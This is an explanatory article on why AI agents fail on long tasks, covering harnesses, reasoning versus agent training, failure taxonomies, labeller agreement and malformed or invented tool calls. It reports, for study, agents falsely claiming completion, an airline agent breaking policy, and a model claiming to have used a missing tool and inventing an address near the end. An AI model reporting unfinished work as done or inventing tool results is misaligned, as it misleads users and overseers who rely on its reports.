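# Agent failures that stronger reasoning alone does not repair

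## What an agent run is, and what reasoning and agent training change

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent combines a language model with software that executes commands in the text the model produces, such as opening a file or searching the web. The software adds the result of each command to the text, and the model continues from there. This cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or something else ends it, and a long task can take hundreds of cycles. Companies now sell agents that write software, browse websites and process records.

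On long tasks, agents fail in ways that recur across models and products. They send commands that the software cannot execute, lose track of what they have already changed, misread the output, stop before the work is done, or report success when they have failed. Meanwhile, language models have become much better at reasoning, which here means solving hard math and science problems by writing out long chains of intermediate steps. Better reasoning may fix some of these agent failures, but finding out which ones requires knowing what happens during a run and which part of the system has changed.

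### One run, step by step

An agent run is one attempt by an agent at a task. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a small Python library for invoices and the request "One of the tests fails. Fix it." The agent has one tool for running shell commands, one for reading files and one for editing them. The run below is invented but ordinary.

1. The model writes a short thought (find out which test fails) and sends a command that runs the test suite. The result comes back: 1 failed, 41 passed. The failing test adds a month to an invoice dated 31 January and gets an error, because there is no 31 February.
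2. The model requests the file with the date function. The function raises the month by one and leaves the day as it was.
3. The model sends an edit that looks up the length of the following month and moves the day back where necessary. The tool confirms the edit.
4. The model runs the suite again. The result is once more 1 failed, 41 passed. The January test now passes, but a December test has broken, because the new line looks up the length of month 13.
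5. The model sends a second edit, which makes January follow December.
6. The model runs the suite a third time, and all 42 tests pass. It writes a final report to the programmer, and the run ends.

Each item is a step, which consists of a thought, an action and the observation that comes back. The action is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For the edit, the arguments are the file path, the text to replace and the new text. The model cannot execute anything itself. The harness, the software around the model, runs its tool calls, assembles the text it reads and controls when the run ends. The model's context is everything it can read at a given step, and the trajectory is the full record of the run.

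*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, describes this loop using three procedures. The state $s_t$ at step $t$ consists of the history so far, the files and the remaining budget. The first procedure builds the context from the state, $c_t = C(s_t)$. The model then samples an action given that context, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t)$. The second procedure, $U$, executes the action and returns an observation $o_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. The third, $T$, checks whether to stop. When the run is over, a scorer scores the whole trajectory between 0 and 1.

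The model acts only on the context $c_t$, never directly on the state $s_t$. In the invoice run, the file on disk is part of the state, while the context holds the copy from step 2, which is out of date after the first edit. The context also grows. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's description of its coding agent, explains that the prompt gets longer as the conversation does, and that hundreds of tool calls can exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. In most agents, the harness then selects what to drop or summarize.

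All five failures could have occurred in this short run. If the model had left the file path out of its edit call in step 3, that would have been a malformed tool call. In step 5, it could have lost track of the state and written its second edit against the old text of the file. It could also have misread the output in step 4, where the summary line is identical to the one in step 1. A model that relied on that line alone would conclude that the first edit had done nothing, and might undo a change that was half right. If the model had ended the run there, with the December test broken and time left, that would have been early stopping. If it had reported at that point that all tests pass, that would have been a false completion claim, whether or not it had seen the December failure.

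### Four things that can improve a run

People often conflate several kinds of progress when they call a system "more agentic". In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) find that people use the phrase for a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task and access to a more consequential environment, none of which implies the others. Four kinds of improvement to a run should also be distinguished: more thinking at the time of use, a better harness, reasoning training and agent-specific training. Only the two kinds of training change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

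More thinking is the simplest of the four. Many models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they act. A user can turn it on or raise its limit. With more thinking, the model in the invoice run might have considered December before its first edit. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of a school laboratory, in which a model has to make violet paint. The model reasons that it needs red and blue and tries to pick up the liquid, but the simulator rejects the action. The model then writes a short revision of its plan, pours the paint instead, and completes the remaining steps without further reasoning. The four are hard to separate in this example, because the model learned when to reason by training on agent tasks.

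The harness can matter as much as the choice of model. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, trace the idea to SWE-agent, whose developers raised a model's score on real software bugs by redesigning the commands it used to work on a code repository, without changing the model. The harness still matters with recent models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 63 command-line tasks under several harnesses. Claude solved 36 tasks with a harness called OpenHands but 19 with a leaner one called PI, while GPT solved 31 with OpenHands and 38 with PI. Each task counted once, so a difference of a few tasks could be luck, but a loss of 17 is harder to attribute to luck. In the medical study, which crossed five smaller open models with five harnesses, Wang and colleagues attribute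 about a quarter of the variance in scores to the harness and its interaction with the model.

*Beyond the Model* (2026), which tested harness components with ten models, attributes the benefits of a harness in software engineering mainly to structured tool use and better-regulated exploration. Li and colleagues point to feedback. PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs hung on a command that never returned, so the model had no result to respond to. A harness that works well for one model can also work poorly for its successor. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes harnesses as collections of assumptions about what a model cannot do, and warns that these become outdated as models improve.

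### Rewards on answers and rewards on whole runs

Reasoning training and agent-specific training both rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running a test suite, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to write a worked solution. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) credits this method with the long written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

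A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at a problem are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's normalized score.

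In reasoning training the attempt is a single response. The model reads a problem, writes its reasoning and an answer, and the episode is over. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, express the aim as maximizing the expected value of $r(a)$, the score of one response $a$. For an agent the aim becomes the expected value of a sum over the run,

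$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step, $T$ here is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Developers can reward intermediate progress, but often $R$ is zero until the end, when a program checks whether the task succeeded. The other change is in where the next state comes from. It now depends on an environment that the model sees only in part and that may respond in ways the model did not expect.

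The dispute about reasoning and agents stems from this difference. In reasoning training, as defined here, no tool returns anything. The training never rewards a valid edit call, and never penalizes a model for assuming that "1 failed, 41 passed" means the same thing both times it appears. If reasoning training reduces such errors, it does so by transfer, with habits learned on mathematics, such as checking a result or considering a special case, carrying over to a setting the training did not contain. That is quite possible, but the habits could also get in the way. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a small model already trained for long reasoning and gave it a code interpreter and more reinforcement learning. The model gradually stopped using the tool unless they first trained it on recorded tool-use runs. It could often solve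 the tasks unaided, so ignoring the tool was not necessarily a mistake, but doing so did not prepare it for work that requires one.

Rewarding whole runs has its own weakness, because the reward is sparse. Zhang cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run but received only one verdict, at the end. *TRACE* (2026) points out that the final reward does not identify which turns made success more or less likely. Under plain GRPO, the faulty first edit in the invoice run would receive as much credit as the edit that repaired it, because the run succeeded. In a failed run, one wrong call at the third turn and dozens of sound ones after it receive the same penalty. Zhang counts 31 methods for agents, or for agents and reasoning together, that try to assign credit more accurately.

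Agent-specific training can also use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded runs. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small open model whose training records include mistaken steps that the model is not trained to reproduce, so that it learns what to do after a mistake without learning to make it.

Imitation and reinforcement learning both measurably change how agents behave, but they need not repair the same failures. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the model in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) needed a median of 98 steps per task on one benchmark, down from 150. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence counted command-line runs in which one of its models kept sending interrupt commands instead of waiting for a stalled terminal. Reinforcement learning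 reduced the share of such runs only slightly, from 12.9% to 11.6%, and subsequent imitation training brought it below 1%. The imitation data included runs from the harness used in the test and the reinforcement learning data did not, so what the model practised on may matter more here than the method.

### The question, stated exactly

Does the rate of a given failure fall when only reasoning improves, or only when developers also train the model on agent runs? Improving reasoning here includes both reasoning training and using a longer thinking mode. The harness, tools and tasks must stay the same, because changing any of them can change the rate on its own. The answer may differ between failures, and some rates may rise.

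Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether stronger reasoning alone can repair agent failures. One widely used measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Zhu and Cai note that the researchers who introduced this measure attribute its growth partly to reliability and adaptation to mistakes, alongside reasoning and tool use. If reasoning alone repairs the failures, then progress on mathematics, where checkable problems are plentiful, is a fair guide to progress on long tasks. If agent-specific training is necessary, the pace depends more on how many realistic environments developers can build and how far the training carries over to work that those environments don't cover.

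The answer also matters for any proposal to keep advancing reasoning while withholding long autonomous operation. Such a proposal assumes that a model can get better at reasoning without also becoming a capable agent. If a strong reasoner is already a competent agent, anyone with access to it can write a harness, and the restriction has to rely on permissions and monitoring. If it is not, leaving out agent-specific training is a real limit, though perhaps an easy one to undo for anyone who can retrain the weights. Yu and colleagues used about 3,000 recorded runs to get their small model calling tools again.

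Comparing two frontier releases of 2026 cannot show whether reasoning training or agent training caused an improvement, because developers now use both. *K2-Horizon* describes a flagship model that was trained on agent runs well before the final stage of training. Its developers then trained separate copies for scientific reasoning, tool use and other skills, and merged their weights into one model. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, the agent share of the imitation data rises from 5.7% to 68.9% over three stages, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning and then on agent tasks. Closed laboratories publish less about their training, but those that sell coding agents have a strong incentive to use both kinds too. The harness may also change between releases, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that a harness update can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays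 the same. So when a new release sends fewer malformed calls and also scores higher in mathematics, the higher score does not show that better reasoning fixed the calls. Comparisons in which developers withhold agent data from one copy of a model are more informative, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports one, under the heading that reasoning alone is insufficient for agents.

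## How failures are sorted and counted

To find out whether a failure has become rarer, someone has to read the records of failed runs and decide what went wrong in each. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, did this for an older model and an early reasoning model. They wrote the paper for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, and in it they introduced the time horizon. They sampled failed runs at random from two OpenAI models, 31 from GPT-4 1106 (the November 2023 version of GPT-4) and 32 from o1, and sorted them by hand. Each run went into one category only:

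- *Poor planning or tool choice*: the agent makes a plan that could not work, or picks tools that cannot do what the plan requires.
- *Incorrect mental math or reasoning*: a wrong calculation or inference at a crucial step causes the run to fail.
- *Premature task abandonment*: the agent breaks off in the middle and submits either a nonsensical answer or a solution it has not checked, often before it has looked at all the code or information it needed.
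- *Repeating failed actions*: the agent keeps doing something that makes no progress, such as rerunning a command that returns an error, and tries nothing else.

| Category | GPT-4 1106 (31 failed runs) | o1 (32 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
| Premature task abandonment | 8 (26%) | 16 (50%) |
| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | 6 (19%) | 7 (22%) |
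| Poor planning or tool choice | 4 (13%) | 6 (19%) |
| Anything else | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |

o1 has stopped going in circles as GPT-4 did, but the cause is unclear. It also appears to give up twice as often as GPT-4 and to reason no better, but neither of these findings holds up.

The comparison is also dated. Kwa and colleagues measured a time horizon of about 9 minutes for GPT-4 1106 and 39 minutes for o1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR has changed its task suite, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but agents in use today are far ahead of either model in the table. Newer studies still have the same problems of interpretation.

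### Shares of failures and rates of failure

METR's counts are shares of failures, so the share that are abandonments can double even if a model abandons tasks no more often. For example, if an older model fails 80 of 100 tasks, and 26% of those failures are abandonments, it abandons about 21 tasks. If a newer model fails 40 of the same tasks, and 50% of those failures are abandonments, it abandons 20. The share has nearly doubled, but the number of abandoned tasks has barely changed. In general, if a model succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its runs, and a fraction $q$ of its failures are abandonments, it abandons $(1-s)\,q$ of all its runs.

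We can do this calculation roughly with the real figures. On HCAST, the largest of METR's task suites, GPT-4 1106 succeeded in 30% of runs and o1 in 54%. If the sampled failures are typical of that suite, GPT-4 abandoned about 18 runs in 100 and o1 about 23. Repeated actions ended about 27 runs in 100 for GPT-4 and 3 for o1, and reasoning errors ended about 14 and 10. So o1 may make fewer reasoning errors than GPT-4, even though the two models' sampled failures include similar numbers of them (6 for GPT-4 and 7 for o1).

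Each failed run gets exactly one label, so when loops make up a smaller share of failures, the combined share of the other categories rises. An agent that spends its whole budget repeating one failing command also has no chance to abandon the task. Abandonment accounts for 26% of all GPT-4's failures and 50% of o1's, but the gap is much smaller when loops are excluded, at 42% for GPT-4 (8 of 19) and 53% for o1 (16 of 30).

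Samples of this size give strong evidence that repeated actions fell, from 12 to 2, but only weak evidence that abandonment rose, from 8 to 16. If the two models had the same underlying share, a gap at least as wide as the first would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 comparisons, and one at least as wide as the second about seven times in 100, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The 95% confidence interval for the abandoned share runs from roughly 12% to 45% for GPT-4 and from 32% to 68% for o1. These calculations assume the labels are correct, and Kwa and colleagues do not report how often a second reader would have chosen the same ones.

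The two models' failures also came from tasks of different difficulty, as Kwa and colleagues point out. Because o1 solved more tasks, its failures came from harder ones, which GPT-4 would mostly have failed too, perhaps in some other way. Small details of a task can also affect how a model fails. In one HCAST task, the agent had to find a fact in something the instructions called "the AR report". Often, o1 searched for that phrase, found nothing because the document was named "ARA report", and guessed. It succeeded 34% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the file names and no longer named the report in the instructions, o1 searched more broadly and succeeded 50% of the time, although people needed more than twice as long. Because o1's tendency to guess early depends this much on wording, it is hard to treat as a fixed property of the model. A fair comparison would give both models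 the same tasks and count abandoned runs per attempt.

A better comparison would also run both models in the same harness, which METR did not do. GPT-4 1106 ran in a simple harness that executes each command the model writes. METR put o1 in a different one because the model seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and acting as an agent generally. In that harness, o1 writes a plan, three commands that follow it and three that ignore it. The model then scores all six commands twice, and the harness executes the one with the highest average. Having to weigh alternatives at every step probably makes an agent less likely to get stuck on a single failing command, so some of the fall from 12 to 2 may be due to the harness.

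Reasoning training may not explain the rest. From reading transcripts, Kwa and colleagues concluded that models got better at recovering from mistakes starting with GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode and ran in the same harness as GPT-4 1106. This is only their impression, since they did not count loops for GPT-4o, but it suggests that models began to escape from loops before the current kind of reasoning model appeared.

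### Categories that do not line up

Several groups have since published their own schemes. Cemri and colleagues built MAST in 2025 for systems in which several agents work together. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does not test on MAST's data because the annotations give the type of failure for a run but not the step at which it happened.

Bi and colleagues' own scheme has ten types in three groups. Reasoning failures include ignoring an instruction and overlooking information already in the context. Control-flow failures are stopping too early, carrying on after the task is finished, and looping. Action failures are tool calls that contradict the agent's reasoning, break the tool's specification, or return an error when run. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses four types for customer-service agents: breaking a company policy, taking the wrong information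 from a tool's output, misinterpreting or inventing context, and "incomplete fulfillment or early stopping". *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) marks the step where a run went wrong. It then labels the phase of the agent's work (planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification) and whether the mistake contradicts the task, the earlier history or something else in the same step.

The same word can mean different things in these schemes. Reasoning errors make up about a fifth of the failures in METR's table, while Qi and colleagues place 61% of the decisive errors in their customer-service runs and 57% of those in their coding runs in the reasoning phase. The two studies used different models and tasks, but METR's category is also narrower. It covers wrong calculations and inferences, while Qi and colleagues also include unchecked assumptions and wrong choices. Wrong choices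 alone account for 41% of the decisive errors in coding, and METR's labellers might have filed some of those wrong choices under planning.

Qi and colleagues conclude that better reasoning grounded in evidence is the most effective single remedy. Their labels cannot establish this, because they record where a mistake surfaced, not what would have prevented it. An agent that draws a false conclusion from a tool's output may need better reasoning or more practice with that kind of output.

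Definitions of stopping early differ just as much. METR's category includes agents that submit an unchecked solution as finished, which is a false completion claim if the solution is wrong. Bi and colleagues compare the final output with the end conditions in the instructions, so a run that the harness cut off at its limit could also fail that check. Saeidi and colleagues group incomplete work with early stopping, although an agent can forget one of a customer's three requests and still continue to the end of the conversation. Qi and colleagues have no category for stopping. Their closest label is missing verification, which accounts for 9% of the decisive errors in coding. The share of "abandoned" runs under one scheme is therefore weak evidence of the share under another.

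Even under a single classification scheme, the share of each failure type varies by task. Saeidi and colleagues sorted the failures of several open models and found that policy violations and misinterpreted context were the main causes on airline and retail tasks, while incomplete fulfilment was the main cause on telehealth and telecom tasks. This supports METR's caution about o1, since the shares can change with the tasks even when the model stays the same.

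### How well labellers agree

Of these four studies, only the one by Qi and colleagues reports how well people agree on labels. Three readers independently labelled each of 400 failed customer-service runs and 86 failed coding runs. The table shows how often two of the readers chose the same label, with Fleiss' kappa in brackets.

| Label | Customer service | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Step of the decisive error | 91.2% (0.91) | 66.7% (0.67) |
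| Phase of the agent's work | 84.0% (0.73) | 61.8% (0.42) |
| What the error contradicts | 68.9% (0.41) | 52.4% (0.38) |

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement that chance would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the customer-service runs, nearly all errors contradict either the task or the earlier history, in almost equal numbers, and two people labelling at random would agree about half the time. That is why 69% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.41. With dozens of steps to choose from, luck hardly helps, and kappa stays close to the raw percentage. The readers agreed better on where a run went wrong than on what kind of mistake it was, which is awkward for tables of failure types like METR's.

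Agreement on the coding runs is lower than the table suggests. Qi and colleagues began with 110 runs and dropped 24 because no two readers chose the same step. If those runs count as zero agreement, the 66.7% falls to about 52%. The readers also saw which tests had failed and which steps three AI models had proposed as the decisive error. Qi and colleagues found that no single model determined the final labels, which matched a given model's proposal in 31% to 77% of runs. Still, three readers who see the same hints are likely to agree more than three who see none.

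Having three people read each run is impractical for most large studies, so they use a model as the judge. Qi and colleagues tested how well this works when the judge sees only the record of the failed run. Their best method found the exact decisive step in 53% of customer-service runs and 24% of coding runs. GPT-5.4, when simply asked, found it in 10% of coding runs. It had earlier proposed labels for the same coding runs after also seeing the failing tests and the task's specification, and those proposals matched the final labels in 56% of runs. Some of that difference may come from readers following the model's suggestions, but knowing why the tests failed presumably makes the decisive step much easier to find.

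Bi and colleagues avoid human disagreement by constructing the failures. They inject a fault of a known type into each of 303 successful runs and check by hand that the result makes sense. Their method asks a model a separate question about each type of failure, such as whether an action matches the reasoning before it, and then selects the fault that best explains the outcome. It named the right type in 42% to 46% of runs, compared with 18% to 21% for a model that read the whole run without these questions. Both sets of figures are generous, because an answer counted as correct if any of the types it listed was the injected one. Naturally occurring faults may also be less clear-cut than injected ones.

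Saeidi and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the causes of failure, then checked the labels by repeating the analysis with GPT-4.1-mini. Both models produced the same two leading causes, but they may still have labeled individual runs differently. Two models could each attribute 50 of 100 runs to policy violations without having any of those runs in common. Both models also come from OpenAI and may make similar errors.

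### The first error, the decisive error and the last visible one

Much of the disagreement arises because a failed run usually contains several mistakes, and anyone assigning one label per run has to choose among them. In 50 failed runs from earlier collections, Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors, or between seven and eight per run on average. Of the 331 that were not decisive, the agents later repaired 62%. Another 7% were left uncorrected but did no harm, for example when an agent miscounted its search results and never used the number.

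One of their customer-service runs shows how much depends on the choice. A traveller asks an airline's agent to move two flights and to upgrade to business class if that costs no more than $200. The agent makes its first mistake at step 9, when it searches for flights without considering the hours the traveller gave. It finds a suitable flight anyway and books it. Upgrading both flights would cost $408, so the traveller asks about upgrading only the outbound flight. At step 25 the agent offers this for $152, although the airline requires the same cabin class on every flight in a reservation. The booking system then charges business class for both flights, and the payment fails. The agent assumes the payment method is the problem and keeps trying gift cards and split payments, which cannot work, until step 43. Finally it transfers the traveller to a human, and the run ends after 49 steps.

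A reader who labels the first error would record an ignored instruction at step 9. One who labels the decisive error would record a broken policy at step 25, as both the human readers and Qi and colleagues' tool did. The last visible error is the retry at step 43, which fits METR's category of repeated failed actions. Most of what the agent does after step 25 is a consequence of that root error, so a count of visible mistakes would make payments look like the agent's main weakness.

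The decisive error is hard to define, though it seems the natural choice. Qi and colleagues call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and continuing correctly from there, would have made the failed run succeed. They then take the earliest such step. Read literally, this definition would include the search at step 9, since a run that goes correctly from there on succeeds. But readers are also instructed to skip mistakes that the agent later corrected or that never affected the outcome, which rules out the search. Nobody reruns the task with the step replaced, so the label remains a judgement about what would have happened.

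Researchers even disagree about which error existing labels mark. Who&When is a public collection of 184 labelled failures from multi-agent systems, and both groups tested their tools on it. Qi and colleagues take its labels to mark decisive errors, and modelled their own instructions on them. Bi and colleagues find that the labels generally mark the first mistake. In one run, the label marks step 4, where a browsing agent returns a page of search results without extracting anything from it. Bi and colleagues consider that a reasonable intermediate step and place the decisive failure at steps 11 and 15, where the agent keeps clicking on the same page. The run ended with a content filter error. A diagnostic tool that selects the repeated clicking gets no credit under the existing label, which Bi and colleagues say partly explains their weaker results on this collection.

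A run can fit more than one of METR's categories. A reasoning error has to have caused the failure, while repeating failed actions describes what the agent was doing as the run went wrong, so the airline run could be classed as either poor planning or repetition. Some of GPT-4's 12 loops may also have begun with a mistake that made every later attempt hopeless. If so, the drop to 2 with o1 could be partly because o1 made fewer of those mistakes, rather than because it responded better when a command failed.

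## Malformed tool calls and calls to tools that do not exist

Faulty tool calls should be easier to count than planning or reasoning errors, because software often rejects them immediately. But most published figures combine several kinds of faulty call. The distinction matters because a harness can prevent one kind without any change to the model, while training on agent tasks can make another kind more common.

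### Four kinds of faulty call

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, trained a small model to control a robot arm, and the single tool they gave it makes a convenient example. The model looks at a picture of a table and calls a function named `robot_action`. The tool's schema, a machine-readable description of what a call must contain, lists three arguments. `action` must be `pick`, `place`, `home` or `done`, `label` names an object or a destination, and `point_2d` gives the coordinates of a point in the picture. Suppose there is a stapler at [180, 457] and a plate at [650, 800], and the model should pick up the stapler. It could go wrong in any of these ways:

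| Fault | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable call | `{"action": "pick", "label": "stapler", "point_2d": [180, 457}` | A bracket is missing, so the harness cannot read the call. |
| Wrong arguments | `{"action": "pick", "label": "stapler", "point_2d": [650, 800]}` | The coordinates are those of the plate. |
| Call not allowed in the current state | `{"action": "place", "label": "plate", "point_2d": [650, 800]}` | The gripper is empty, so there is nothing to place. |
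| Invented tool call | `open_drawer({"label": "desk drawer"})` | The model has no tool with this name. |

A call to a real tool can also count as an invented tool call, such as when a user asks for the time and the model calls `robot_action` instead of explaining that it has no clock.

A call with wrong arguments can be hard to distinguish from a call that the state does not allow. If an earlier step moved the stapler, a call with the stapler's old coordinates has wrong arguments, but only because the model is using outdated information about the table. Both kinds of call often result from an earlier mistake, as the failed payments in the airline run did.

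### What constrained output can rule out

A harness can make unparseable calls almost impossible by constraining the model's output to the schema. A model writes a call one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one. With constrained output, the software first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call, given what the model has written so far, and discards the rest. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for token $x$, and $V$ is the set of tokens that remain, the software picks from

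$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \in V} p(y)}, \qquad x \in V.$$

Suppose each word is one token, and the model has just written `"action": "` and gives `grab` a probability of 60%, `pick` 30% and `place` 10%. The schema does not allow `grab`, so the software discards it, and the probabilities of `pick` and `place` rise to 75% and 25%. In the same way, the software prevents the model from finishing the call until it has supplied all three arguments and closed every bracket. The call can still break off if the model reaches its output limit.

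This also prevents arguments that the schema forbids, such as a word in place of a number. If the constraint covers the tool's name, the model cannot call `open_drawer` either. But the constraint cannot enforce anything that the schema leaves out. The plate's coordinates and the stapler's are both valid pairs of integers, and `place` is permitted whether or not the gripper is empty. The schema also does not record that a user wants something none of the tools can do. A harness that requires a call at every step could even cause an invented tool call in that situation, because the model can neither call the missing tool nor explain that it lacks one. If the model has no tools, there is no schema to enforce, and the model can write in ordinary text that it has used a tool.

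Developers can often prevent unparseable calls without stronger reasoning or agent-specific training, so it may not matter much which of the two works better for those calls, though it does matter for the other faults.

### How often models get calls wrong

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks. In a typical task, an agent might start from a user ID and have to find the order, then the return request, and then whether the refund has gone through. The agent searches a collection of 1,665 tools, can call only the tools its searches have returned, and needs at least five calls to finish.

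Their invalid-call rate is the share of calls that the harness could not parse, that had the wrong argument names, that used a tool the agent had not yet found, or that came before the agent had the inputs the tool required. It does not count a wrong value as a fault if the argument name is right.

| Model | Invalid calls | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.9% | 52.2% |
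| Qwen3-14B | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.7% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4 made about six calls per task, judging by the average length of its runs and its ratio of searches to calls. At its rate of invalid calls, that is roughly one invalid call every three tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about seven calls per task and one invalid call every twenty tasks. None of the ten models is among the strongest of autumn 2026, so the best current rates may be lower.

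A model can make few invalid calls and still do the work badly. Qwen3-14B made about 32 calls per task, hardly searched for new tools, and solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.44 between invalid calls and accuracy, but with only ten models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about a fifth of the time.

They also sort the failed runs of four models by cause. One category, "Format Error", covers runs that failed because of an invalid format in a tool call or a search request. In one example, repeated invalid calls ended the run before the agent had found a workable path. They show the size of this category only in a chart, but it must be below 30% for at least two of the models. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made some progress, then left every path to the answer and never returned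 to one. Format errors and two other categories make up the rest.

The rate of invalid calls also depends on task length. Qwen3-8B made none on 185 tasks that needed a single tool call, and solved 86% of them. It could clearly format a call correctly, so its 6% on the longer tasks probably reflects the demands of a longer run, such as remembering which tools it has found and which inputs it already has.

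Some studies examine only calls that the harness accepts. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, counts executed calls whose output signals a failure. The rate ranges from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.3% for file operations to 11% for terminal commands. Not all of these calls are mistakes. The first call in the invoice run would probably count as an error by this measure, because a test suite with a failing test normally exits with an error code, but running the suite was the right thing to do.

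*StateMirror* (2026) reports much higher figures for coding agents, with at least one "hallucinated" tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs. But it uses the term differently, for calls that rest on false assumptions about the environment, which would mostly count as wrong arguments or calls not allowed in the current state. Such calls appear in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones, so agents often make them and still succeed.

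### Faulty calls before and after agent-specific training

None of these counts separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of agent-specific training. Studies that measure the same model before and after training come closer to doing so.

The robot model began as Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, which already wrote out its reasoning before it answered. Before training on robot tasks, it made a format error in 1,351 of 1,503 test episodes, or 90%. Wang and colleagues count missing calls, calls that the harness could not parse, and invalid tools or arguments as format errors. After training, the model made such an error in 18 episodes, or 1.2%. It had first learned to imitate 65,000 examples that each ended in a valid call, then went through reinforcement learning that penalized malformed calls directly. So the starting model's reasoning was not enough to get the format right, at least at this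 small size. The test tasks were new to the trained model but the tool was not, and a model that has mastered one schema may still make errors with another. Constraining the output format might have prevented many of the same errors without training.

*ToolRLA* (2026) uses a broader measure, the rate of tool invocation errors on a benchmark of 500 queries. The error rate fell from 55% in the untrained model to 38% after imitation and 14% after reinforcement learning, while the share of completed tasks rose from 40% to 68% and then 91%. The reward scored parts of each call separately and penalized tool names that did not exist. Simpler rewards left the error rate between 21% and 26%. Wrong parameter values, mostly badly formatted IDs and dates, were the largest group (39%) in a manual analysis of 200 of the remaining failures. Nonexistent tool names made up 9%. The paper describes this as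 a fall from about 8% after imitation, but the two percentages presumably measure different things, so they don't show whether this fault became rarer.

Training can also help a model repair a failed call. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* tests this directly.

The 2026 paper tested a model before and after reinforcement learning on agent tasks. In each test, the model chose the next action in 191 partial runs that contained a failed tool call. It corrected the call in 27.2% of cases before training and 41.4% after. In one example, the trained model removed an argument that the tool did not support.

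Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that tool-calling scores can change substantially with the random seed, the system prompt and the template that formats the conversation, so exact rates are somewhat uncertain. These differences could change the ranking of models with similar scores, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 90% to 1%.

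### When the right tool does not exist

A model can learn to write better tool calls without learning when not to make one. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with requests that models could not fulfil because the necessary tool was missing. For each of 296 tools, they wrote two requests that only that tool could answer. In the no-tool test, the model had no tools, and the request asked it to use the missing one by name. In the irrelevant-tool test, it had one tool that could not help, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should have said that it lacked the necessary tool. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the answers. When asked to look up a restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave a street in "Foodville, USA".

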